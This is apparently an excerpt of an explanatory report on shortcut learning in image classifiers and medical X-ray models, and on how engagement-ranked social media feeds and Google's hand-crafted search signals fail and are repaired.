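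To reduce the network's reliance on texture, the team redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless in training, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. The new network gave the shape answer 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original, and handled almost every kind of distortion better, except blur. But its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, down from 92.9%. Training on both sets and then briefly on the ordinary one raised that accuracy to 93.3%, and also improved the score for locating objects in PASCAL pictures from 70.7 to 75.1.

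The fix worked, at least on these tests, but it is less clear whether the networks had been biased towards texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed pictures themselves favoured texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape, and it often brought along contours and colours from its source picture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise shows examples where the supposedly pure texture contained shape. The people tested had answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have nudged them towards shape.

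Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted large shapes by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and small shapes by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the strong edges.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training | People |
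|---|---|---|---|
| Small shapes damaged | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Large shapes damaged | 83% | – | – |
| Texture reduced | 80% | – | – |

On this evidence, the standard network depended mostly on small shapes, such as parts of an outline, and not on texture. The result for texture is weaker than it looks, because by the team's own measurements that kind of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling removed about four fifths of the shape information. Damage to small shapes also reduced people's performance the most, but by far less than it reduced the standard network's.

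If Burgert and colleagues are right, the explanation for why the painting-style pictures repaired the network is partly wrong. They cite a study in which such pictures made networks more robust without any link to shape. This hardly matters to developers who only wanted a more robust network, but it matters a lot to those who want to predict the next failure, because the two explanations lead them to test for different things.

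### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained CNNs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. The networks could identify an X-ray's source with more than 99.9% accuracy.

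Ranking patients by hospital alone, without any information about their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Pooling data from the two hospitals produced the best internal score but did not prevent a large drop elsewhere.

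The study appeared about a year after the NIH released its X-rays. Less than two years later, developers of COVID-19 detectors made almost the same mistake in a worse form. Many took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models within months of their publication. In one version, the positive examples were 408 images that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, while the negative examples were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

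Heatmaps often highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because the sources had positioned patients differently.

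An obvious fix is to remove everything except the lungs from the images, which removes the markers. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) reported in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that models trained on such images still had nearly perfect scores that did not carry over to real clinical data. They suspected that the models were relying on contrast and sharpness, which vary with the equipment and its software and affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image.

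Their test, which needed no heatmap, used only X-rays of healthy patients. They changed the sharpness of half the images and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. Because none of the patients was ill, the network could learn nothing about disease. They then checked that its AUC was close to 0.5 on COVID-19 data believed to be free of the shortcut and 1.0 on data where they had planted it. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the network separated positive from negative patients by sharpness alone with an AUC of 0.84. A second network, trained on contrast, reached 0.81.

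The repair that held was to collect the data differently. Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan, had taken its positive and negative X-rays in the same hospitals during the same months. Zhang and colleagues compared the AUC of a model trained on them with that of a model trained on COVIDx:

| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | University of Wisconsin | Valencia hospitals | US multi-hospital collection |
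|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

As a result, the headline figure was much lower, 0.78 instead of 1.00. Taking positive and negative X-rays from the same region is not enough either. DeGrave and colleagues also combined positive and negative X-rays from the same part of Spain, but from different hospitals and periods, and their models again did badly on outside data.

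A good result on outside data can be misleading, as was already clear from the radiomics signature that mostly measured tumour size. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in every collection they tried. If men tested positive more often in all of these collections, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass every external test.

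### Frequency shortcuts and foundation models

Some recent studies look for cues that people can't point to in a picture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that a model can use alone to reach its answer.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for frequency shortcuts by removing about 95% of the frequencies from ImageNet pictures and checking which objects a model could still recognise. In the most extreme case, a small CNN recognised 66% of the complete pictures of window screens but 94% of those with only the selected frequencies, so the other frequencies apparently made recognition harder. Newer transformer networks, which relate all parts of an image to one another,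 also had frequency shortcuts.

Whether shortcuts did harm depended on the test. Models did better on the categories with shortcuts when the test pictures were new photographs or had noise and blur added, because most of the texture remained. They did worse on the same categories when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. A developer who used only the first kind of test would conclude that the models were robust.

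Şirin and colleagues studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples or fabrics. Their networks relied mainly on a few low frequencies, although the higher ones contained more useful information. Removing the low frequencies from both the training and the test pictures improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and up to 40% on pictures with artificial fog. Because the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures too, a developer might have noticed the problem. However, removing the low frequencies also makes a model more sensitive to damage in the fine detail.

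The study also covered foundation models, large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. On pictures of ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5% on ordinary pictures and 4% on damaged ones, so it still had a mild shortcut. DINOv3, with about ten times as many weights, showed no such gain. The accuracy of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, collapsed without low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues call this dependence a strong bias, but it doesn't meet their definition of a shortcut, which requires accuracy to improve when the cue is removed.

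Larger size and specialised training did not reliably prevent models from relying on shortcuts. On tissue samples, a small network trained from scratch reached 84% accuracy, and removing low frequencies raised this to 88%. Of two foundation models built for such images, each more than ten times larger, one reached 82% and the other 90%.

Further training can undo a repair. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object. After training in which texture was a poor guide, networks identified the object in 30.5% of pictures where the two conflicted, and gave the answer that matched the texture in 6.8%. The researchers then trained the same networks on pictures where texture was a highly reliable guide. One pass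 through these pictures cut the share of objects identified in the conflicting pictures from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. Developers routinely adapt existing models to new data, so they can undo a repair without knowing that anyone had made it.

### Did learned features create the shortcuts?

In another experiment, Park and colleagues took ten ways of describing pictures of handwritten digits, including raw pixels, two untrained networks and several modern pretrained ones, and fitted a simple classifier to each. When texture had matched the digit perfectly in training, average accuracy on pictures where the two conflicted was 0.5%, so none of the ten can have exceeded 5%. The easy cue was enough to cause this failure whether or not the features had been trained, although a perfectly reliable cue is an extreme case.

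The X-ray models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When DeGrave and colleagues replaced their large network with simpler models, the drop in performance at new hospitals was no smaller. But even the simplest of these models used features from a pretrained network, so the experiment didn't test how well engineered features would have done.

Better tests clearly account for part of the apparent increase in shortcuts. The model that relied on the source tag used engineered features, and its shortcut went unnoticed for about eight years, until researchers found it with a method they had originally developed for neural networks. The faults of the COVID-19 models came to light within months. These are only two cases, and a pandemic attracts more scrutiny than a photo benchmark, but they give no sign that shortcuts became harder to find once networks learned their own features.

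Developers did lose the ability to exclude some shortcuts before training. HOG evens out contrast, so a classifier using it probably could not have exploited much of the contrast difference in COVIDx. SIFT works on greyscale pictures, so the Fisher vector model could not have learned to associate aeroplanes with blue borders. But it did learn to associate them with a featureless area at the top of the picture, which works almost as well.

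## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement, 2009 to 2026

An image classifier can learn from correct labels because people can say whether a photograph shows a horse, but there is no comparable label for which of 1,500 posts a person should see first. Developers of social media feeds therefore trained models to predict actions they could record, such as clicks, replies or viewing time, and ranked posts by those predictions. This kind of ranking target is called an engagement objective. People still decide which actions count and by how much, so a feed can rank posts badly because its predictions are inaccurate or because its developers rewarded the wrong action.

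### EdgeRank, a formula with three factors

The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) dates Facebook's first algorithm for ordering posts to 2009. The formula, EdgeRank, treated every action on a post, such as publishing it or commenting on it, as an "edge". The Next Web (2011) listed its three factors. Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who acted, weight measured how much that kind of action counted, and time decay reduced the value of older actions. Facebook multiplied the three numbers for each edge and added up the products. With invented values:

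| Post | Action | Affinity | Weight | Decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's photo | Sister posts it yesterday | 0.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| Sister's photo | A friend comments an hour ago | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Colleague's link | Colleague posts it just now | 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The photo scores 1.98 and the link 0.40, so the photo comes first. Anyone who knows the formula can foresee some of its side effects. Old posts return to the top when a friend comments on them. If affinity depends on past interactions, a viewer who ignores someone for a while will see fewer of that person's posts and have fewer chances to interact, which will lower the affinity further.

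Facebook soon replaced the formula with machine learning. According to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* (August 2013), the company had made the change about two and a half years earlier and stopped using the name EdgeRank at that time. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for feed ranking, estimated that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. It still used affinity, weight and decay as factors, but nobody could calculate a post's score by hand any more.

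### Predicted actions and hand-set weights

Most large feeds now work in two steps. First, a model estimates the probability that this viewer will like, repost or reply to this post. It learns from logs of which posts people saw and what they did next. Second, a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

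Training sets the weights inside the model, but people choose the weights in this formula. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version that Twitter, now X, published in 2023. A neural network with several thousand inputs scored the candidates, and the formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. The table applies that one change to three invented posts:

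| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political insult | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.450 | 0.195 |
| News article | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.353 | 0.225 |
| Holiday photo | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.240 |

The photo's first score, for example, is 0.5 × 0.34 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.325. Changing from the old weight to the new one moves the insult from first place to last, although the predictions stay the same.

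Changing the weights may affect a real feed much less. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking system, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and then tried X's 2026 weights. The order of the posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995. A weight's effect depends on how the predictions vary across millions of posts, so nobody can determine it from the formula alone.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

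Until 2012 YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. Suppose 100 people open a video with a misleading title and leave after 10 seconds, while 50 people open another video and watch for five minutes. The first video gets twice as many clicks but only 17 minutes of viewing, compared with 250 for the second. In 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time. It kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there.

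Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described a later version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a standard classifier to separate clicked videos from ignored ones, but weighted each click by the minutes watched so that the classifier could predict viewing time. If YouTube showed a video 1,000 times and 20 people watched it for five minutes each, the clicks would have a total weight of 100 and the other 980 showings a weight of one each. The model would learn odds of 100/980, or about 0.102, which is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing.

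Ranking by watch time fixed the problem of abandoned videos but counted an hour that someone regretted the same as one they enjoyed. According to Goodrow, YouTube noticed in 2015 that sensational tabloid videos were appearing on homepages, and took steps to demote them. It also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time". Few people answer such surveys, so YouTube trained another model to predict viewers' answers. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules. It relied on human evaluators to train the system that identified them.

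YouTube's engineers understood clickbait well enough to choose a target that removed it, but each new target had its own gaps. The main evidence here is YouTube's own account, which naturally emphasises the problems the company fixed.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends. Internal documents taken by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed how the company scored these interactions. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30. The Washington Post reported that emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

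One Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that this was possible. After the 2018 change, European political parties told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking rewarded attacks. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% to 80% negative. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

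In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of a reaction in its ranking from five times that of a like to four times. It set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active on the platform.

Staff had predicted the failure, found its cause, and could repair it by changing a number, but the repair took about three years. The delay seems to have had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty. For example, staff proposed removing a part of the ranking that promoted posts the model predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook made this change for civic and health topics in spring 2020, but according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to extend it if it would materially reduce the number of meaningful interactions.

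These documents overstate how well staff predicted failures in general, because Haugen and the journalists selected them, and a warning that came true is much more newsworthy than one that didn't. Facebook said that the reports were misleading and that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions. The documents can't settle whether it was, but they are good evidence of what happened to this one weight.

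### Wrong predictions and wrong weights

A developer can often catch a wrong prediction by waiting for the outcome. If a model predicts that 5% of viewers will click and only 3% do, the developer can see the error in the logs. Covington and colleagues found that their model underrated new videos because it had learned average popularity over several weeks of past data. They gave the network the age of each training example as an extra input and set it to zero when making live recommendations. The predictions then followed the rise and fall in a video's popularity after upload.

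Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described another error in 2019, in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. People click the top recommendation partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on clicks tends to reinforce its own past rankings. The team added a small separate network to learn the effect of position, and left that effect out when ranking new videos. In both cases engineers traced the error to how the data was generated and corrected it with a hand-designed input.

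The logs don't show when people have chosen the wrong action to reward, because the model may predict that action perfectly. X's reply weight is probably an example. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their values. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect, and that people often replied to posts they disagreed with. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

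Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to attract attention) and that X had known this. A month earlier, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. Bier said this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he published no measurements.

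The code suggests that the boost is fourfold, not fifteenfold. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August 2026 release, found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is original. If a stranger's insult has a reply probability of 0.03, replies add 0.15 to its score, while a friend's original post with a probability of only 0.01 gets 0.20. X left its predictions unchanged and repaired the feed by writing a rule that gives some of them more weight.

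Li and Gao propose a different repair, based on a different view of replies. They consider replies and quotes thoughtful because writing takes effort, and likes and reposts impulsive. In their data, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts that linked to unreliable sources, against 46.4% on posts that linked to reliable ones. The weighted sum lets many predicted likes make up for a lack of predicted replies. The researchers tried 2,083 sets of weights in simulation, and 74.3% widened the gap in exposure in favour of unreliable sources. A gate that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better, cutting the unreliable posts' share of exposure by about 8%.

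But this gate could easily promote the angry arguments that Epstein and colleagues found, because replies may be a good sign when screening for misinformation but a bad one when screening for ragebait. The simulation didn't measure anger, and no real users tried the gate, so X's engineers would have had little basis for choosing it over Bier's fix.

Some ranking failures involve neither the predictor nor the weights. The Verge reported in 2022 that a software bug dating from 2019 had stopped Facebook's system from demoting posts properly, and views of some harmful content had risen by as much as 30%. Engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed in October 2021 but could not find the cause, and the surge faded and returned several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. This ordinary programming error took about five months to trace, longer than the faults of many learned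 components.

### Experiments on what feeds do

Twitter ran the largest experiment on a feed's political effects. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it randomly assigned about 1% of users to keep a chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group to measure amplification, the extra reach that tweets from a set of accounts had among users with the ranked timeline. If tweets reached 5% of the chronological group and 10% of the ranked group, amplification was 100%.

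Twitter's ranked timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The team found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. When Twitter published these results in 2021, five years after the launch, it said it didn't know why the difference occurred, even though it had the code, the model and a randomised control group.

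*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest from accounts that user followed. The users judged both sets. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, against 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, against 38%. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but so did the share of tweets from the other side.

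Changing a feed can alter what people see without measurably changing their attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those users spent less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content but considerably more from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In a parallel study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

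Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its standard feed during the election to suppress unreliable news, so the comparison can't show what the usual feed would have done. Three months may also be too short, and moving one person to another feed doesn't change what their friends see or what publishers choose to write.

Later experiments on X found that changing people's feeds affected their attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing more or fewer hostile, anti-democratic posts shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, but they tested only the effect of one type of content, not of X's algorithm as a whole.

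In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the "For You" or the chronological feed for seven weeks, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). People who switched to "For You" moved towards conservative positions on several topics. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. The study found no effect on party identification or hostility between parties.

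Returning everyone to a chronological feed would remove the algorithm but not the changes it had already made to people's lists of followed accounts. This asymmetry may help explain the null results on Facebook, where participants had used the ranked feed for years before the experiment turned it off.

Another possible fix is to let people choose the objective. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users pick values for their feeds, and a language model rated posts by those values. It found that the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. However, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) warns that feeds ranked by stated values could merely echo people's tastes.

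### X removes its hand-engineered features

In January 2026 X released code for a new "For You" feed, which uses a transformer adapted from the language model Grok. X claims in the accompanying notes to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The transformer predicts 15 possible reactions to each post, based on the user's history of likes, replies and other actions.

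The claim is reasonable for the inputs that measure relevance, but a lot of the ranking still depends on rules that people wrote:

| Part of the feed | How it works in the January 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Relevance of a post to a viewer | The transformer learns it from past actions |
| Value of each predicted action | A weighted sum |
| Several posts by one author | A rule lowers the score of repeated authors |
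| Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | A separate rule adjusts the score |
| Posts that X must not show | Ten filters before scoring and two after selection |

X kept written rules where it needed predictable behaviour. People who block an account expect never to see it again, and a filter can guarantee that but a prediction can't. Google kept even more of its search ranking under direct human control.

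PPC Land (2026) noted that the release did not include the numerical weights, the training data or a trained model. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that the new code was less transparent than it seemed. In his view, preferences for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, and measurements that favoured Republicans over Democrats were visible in earlier versions of the code. Any such bias would now be inside the trained model, which could learn to favour angry content without anyone instructing it to.

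The 2023 code labeled posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans, but Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only for statistics, and soon deleted them. Paid accounts are a better example of a hand-set boost. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of blue-checkmark subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. These boosts no longer run in the 2025 version. Instead, the ranking model receives the author's checkmark as an input and may raise or lower the score because of it.

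Anyone could read the old multiplier for the checkmark, but to measure the checkmark's effect now, a researcher would have to run the production model on the same posts with and without it, as Bekavac and Mayer suggest. X has not released that model. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where running parts depended on something missing from the release. For example, the code includes filters for posts that Grok labels as spam, but not Grok's definition of spam.

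This supports Wiedemann's main point about legibility. It doesn't show that the 2026 model favours the right, which Wiedemann did not test. Huszár and colleagues measured Twitter's feed in 2020, and Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, so both studied earlier systems.

People can also mistake a learned pattern for a hidden rule, or the reverse. PPC Land argues that X's model demotes posts with links because people who follow a link stop engaging with X. This is plausible, but the cited test took place in October 2024, long before the release of this code. The test found that posts with links got 94% fewer views, which doesn't show whether the penalty was learned or written by hand.

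### The weights become public

Later releases answered some of the criticism. In May 2026, X added a small trained version of the model that outsiders can run, along with classifiers for spam and rule-breaking posts (X, 2026). On 13 August, it published the working weights and more of the filtering code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, the update also let users check whether X had restricted their posts.

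According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like now has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting a post −234. Five adjustments follow the weighted sum. One multiplies the score of an author's first post by 1, the second by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34, with a minimum of 0.25. These numbers fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of earlier posts by that author. Another adjustment multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. The code also includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted next to it.

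The formula multiplies the report weight of 234 by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports it has received. If that probability is 0.0001, the penalty is 0.0234, about as much as a like probability of 0.047 adds at the like weight of 0.5. Many people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X had to add a long comment to the code to explain the mistake.

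Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system. Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

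## Why Google Search kept hand-crafted ranking signals

X handed its feed's relevance judgments to a transformer in 2026, but Google's search engineers still shaped most of their ranking signals by hand in 2025 and said this made the signals easier to repair. Two senior engineers, Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim, described the ranking system in calls with an expert witness and Google's lawyers during the US government's antitrust case over Google's dominance of web search. Notes of the calls became public as court exhibits, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

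### Fitting a curve

A signal is a number that measures either a property of a page or how well the page matches a search. Google uses more than 100 raw signals. Kim called three of them fundamental: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks, which historically meant how long people stayed on the page before returning to the results. Together they determine topicality, a score for how relevant the page is to the search. A separate quality score measures trustworthiness and depends mostly on the site.

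To make a signal, engineers look at data, choose a curve that turns a raw measurement into a score, and set its thresholds. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the measurement is the number of seconds, x, that people stay on a page, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 30)/10)). A 10-second visit scores 0.12, a 30-second visit 0.50 and a 60-second visit 0.95. This curve would undervalue dictionary pages, where people find what they need in 10 seconds. An engineer who noticed this could move the midpoint from 30 to 10 seconds for dictionary searches, so that a 10-second visit would score 0.50.

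The name "hand-crafted" is slightly misleading, because most of these signals are also fitted to data. Engineers sometimes pick a curve's midpoint themselves, but for most signals they run a regression, which fits the curve to page content, clicks and the judgments of paid human raters. Unlike with a neural network, people choose what each signal measures and the shape of its curve, leaving only a few numbers to fit. According to an internal slide described in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, a million human ratings were more than enough to tune the curves.

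### Tracing a bad result

During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging screen. It showed how Google had expanded the query, for example by interpreting "umass" as University of Massachusetts. It also listed the ten results with their total scores and their scores on every top-level signal, and could compare any two results signal by signal.

Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. In this invented example, a mass-produced article outranks the manufacturer's manual in a search for how to reset a thermostat. Each raw signal's points are its weight times the base-2 logarithm of its value, and the total is topicality plus quality.

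| Signal | Weight | Manual, raw | Manual, points | Article, raw | Article, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 1 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 6 |
| Matching words | 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Clicks | 1 | 32 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| **Topicality** | | | **16** | | **17** |
| **Quality** | 0.5 | 16 | **2** | 8 | **1.5** |
| **Total** | | | **18** | | **18.5** |

The article scores 3 points more than the manual on links, but 2 fewer on clicks and 0.5 fewer on quality, so an engineer would look at the links first. If 56 of the article's 64 links come from the publisher's own websites, ignoring them leaves 8 links, worth 3 points. The article's total falls to 15.5, and the manual moves to the top.

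The logarithm stops very large values from dominating the score, since going from 8 links to 16 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Google also makes each signal's effect monotonic, so raising the signal always moves the score in the same direction. The engineer therefore knows that removing links cannot raise the article's score. If the model rewarded links on long pages and penalised them on short ones, the engineer would have to check the page's length to predict whether the score would rise or fall.

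But a fix to a readable score can still do harm. If the engineer instead capped the count at 16 links per page, the manual would still rank higher, with 18 points to 16.5, but a popular page with 1,024 genuine links would drop from 10 points to 4.

Google checks for such side effects by running a proposed change on a fixed set of searches, as Nayak explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). A set might contain 15,000 searches whose results raters have already scored, so they only have to score the pages that the change adds to the results. This check works equally well for a neural network, but it averages over a sample, so it can easily miss a terrible result for a rare search.

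### Kim's reason, and how far to trust it

Kim said Google hand-crafts the vast majority of its signals because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". For example, engineers can change how a signal treats unusual cases after bad publicity, although Kim said the right cut-offs are difficult to find.

The exhibits are summaries by someone else, so they may not reproduce the engineers' exact words. The engineers also worked for Google, which was trying to avoid sharing its search data with competitors. The exhibits repeatedly mention how much work the signals took and how easily a rival could copy them from the data, and both points were useful to Google's case. Google was still fighting the order to disclose data in January 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026).

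But Google's caution about learned ranking long predates the lawsuit, which began in 2020. *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) relays two explanations from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research: the engineers believed they could do better than a learned model, and they worried that it might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike its training data. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) adds that Google was already running a learned ranker in parallel, with very similar results, but did not fully trust it.

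This makes it unlikely that Google invented its preference for hand-crafted signals just for court. But Norvig's second explanation is about anticipating failures, while Kim's is about diagnosing and fixing them. Google may have had both concerns, or its stated reason may have changed over the years. Kim's account explains why a team might prefer readable signals, but neither exhibit records how long any failure took to fix, so we can't tell how much time those signals saved.

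### The comparison with Bing

According to the US Department of Justice's notes, Kim considered this approach a big advantage over Microsoft's Bing. Kim said that Microsoft used machine learning to build very complex functions, which made faults hard to find and fix, and that deep learning had made the problem worse.

Microsoft's *RankNet*, a history by Chris Burges, who helped build Bing's ranking, is mostly about speed. It describes three generations of the ranking system. The first was a neural network trained on pairs of pages that people had rated for the same search. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the better page's score and lower the other's. This took a couple of hours on one machine, whereas the previous system had needed several days on a cluster. The second generation gave more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. The third replaced the network with boosted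 trees, a large set of small decision trees whose outputs add up to the score.

Burges concluded that fast training mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because it allowed more experiments and larger datasets. A team that can retrain in hours can try many fixes for a bad result without knowing its cause. Kim's argument doesn't cover this kind of repair, and Burges doesn't say how well it fixed individual failures.

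The two companies also differed less than Kim's description suggests. Burges explains in *Machine Learning for Industry* that Bing computed several thousand features for each page, such as whether its title contained a word from the search, and used a learned model to combine them into one score. People had written many of these features, as at Google. The main difference was that people at Google also decided how to combine them.

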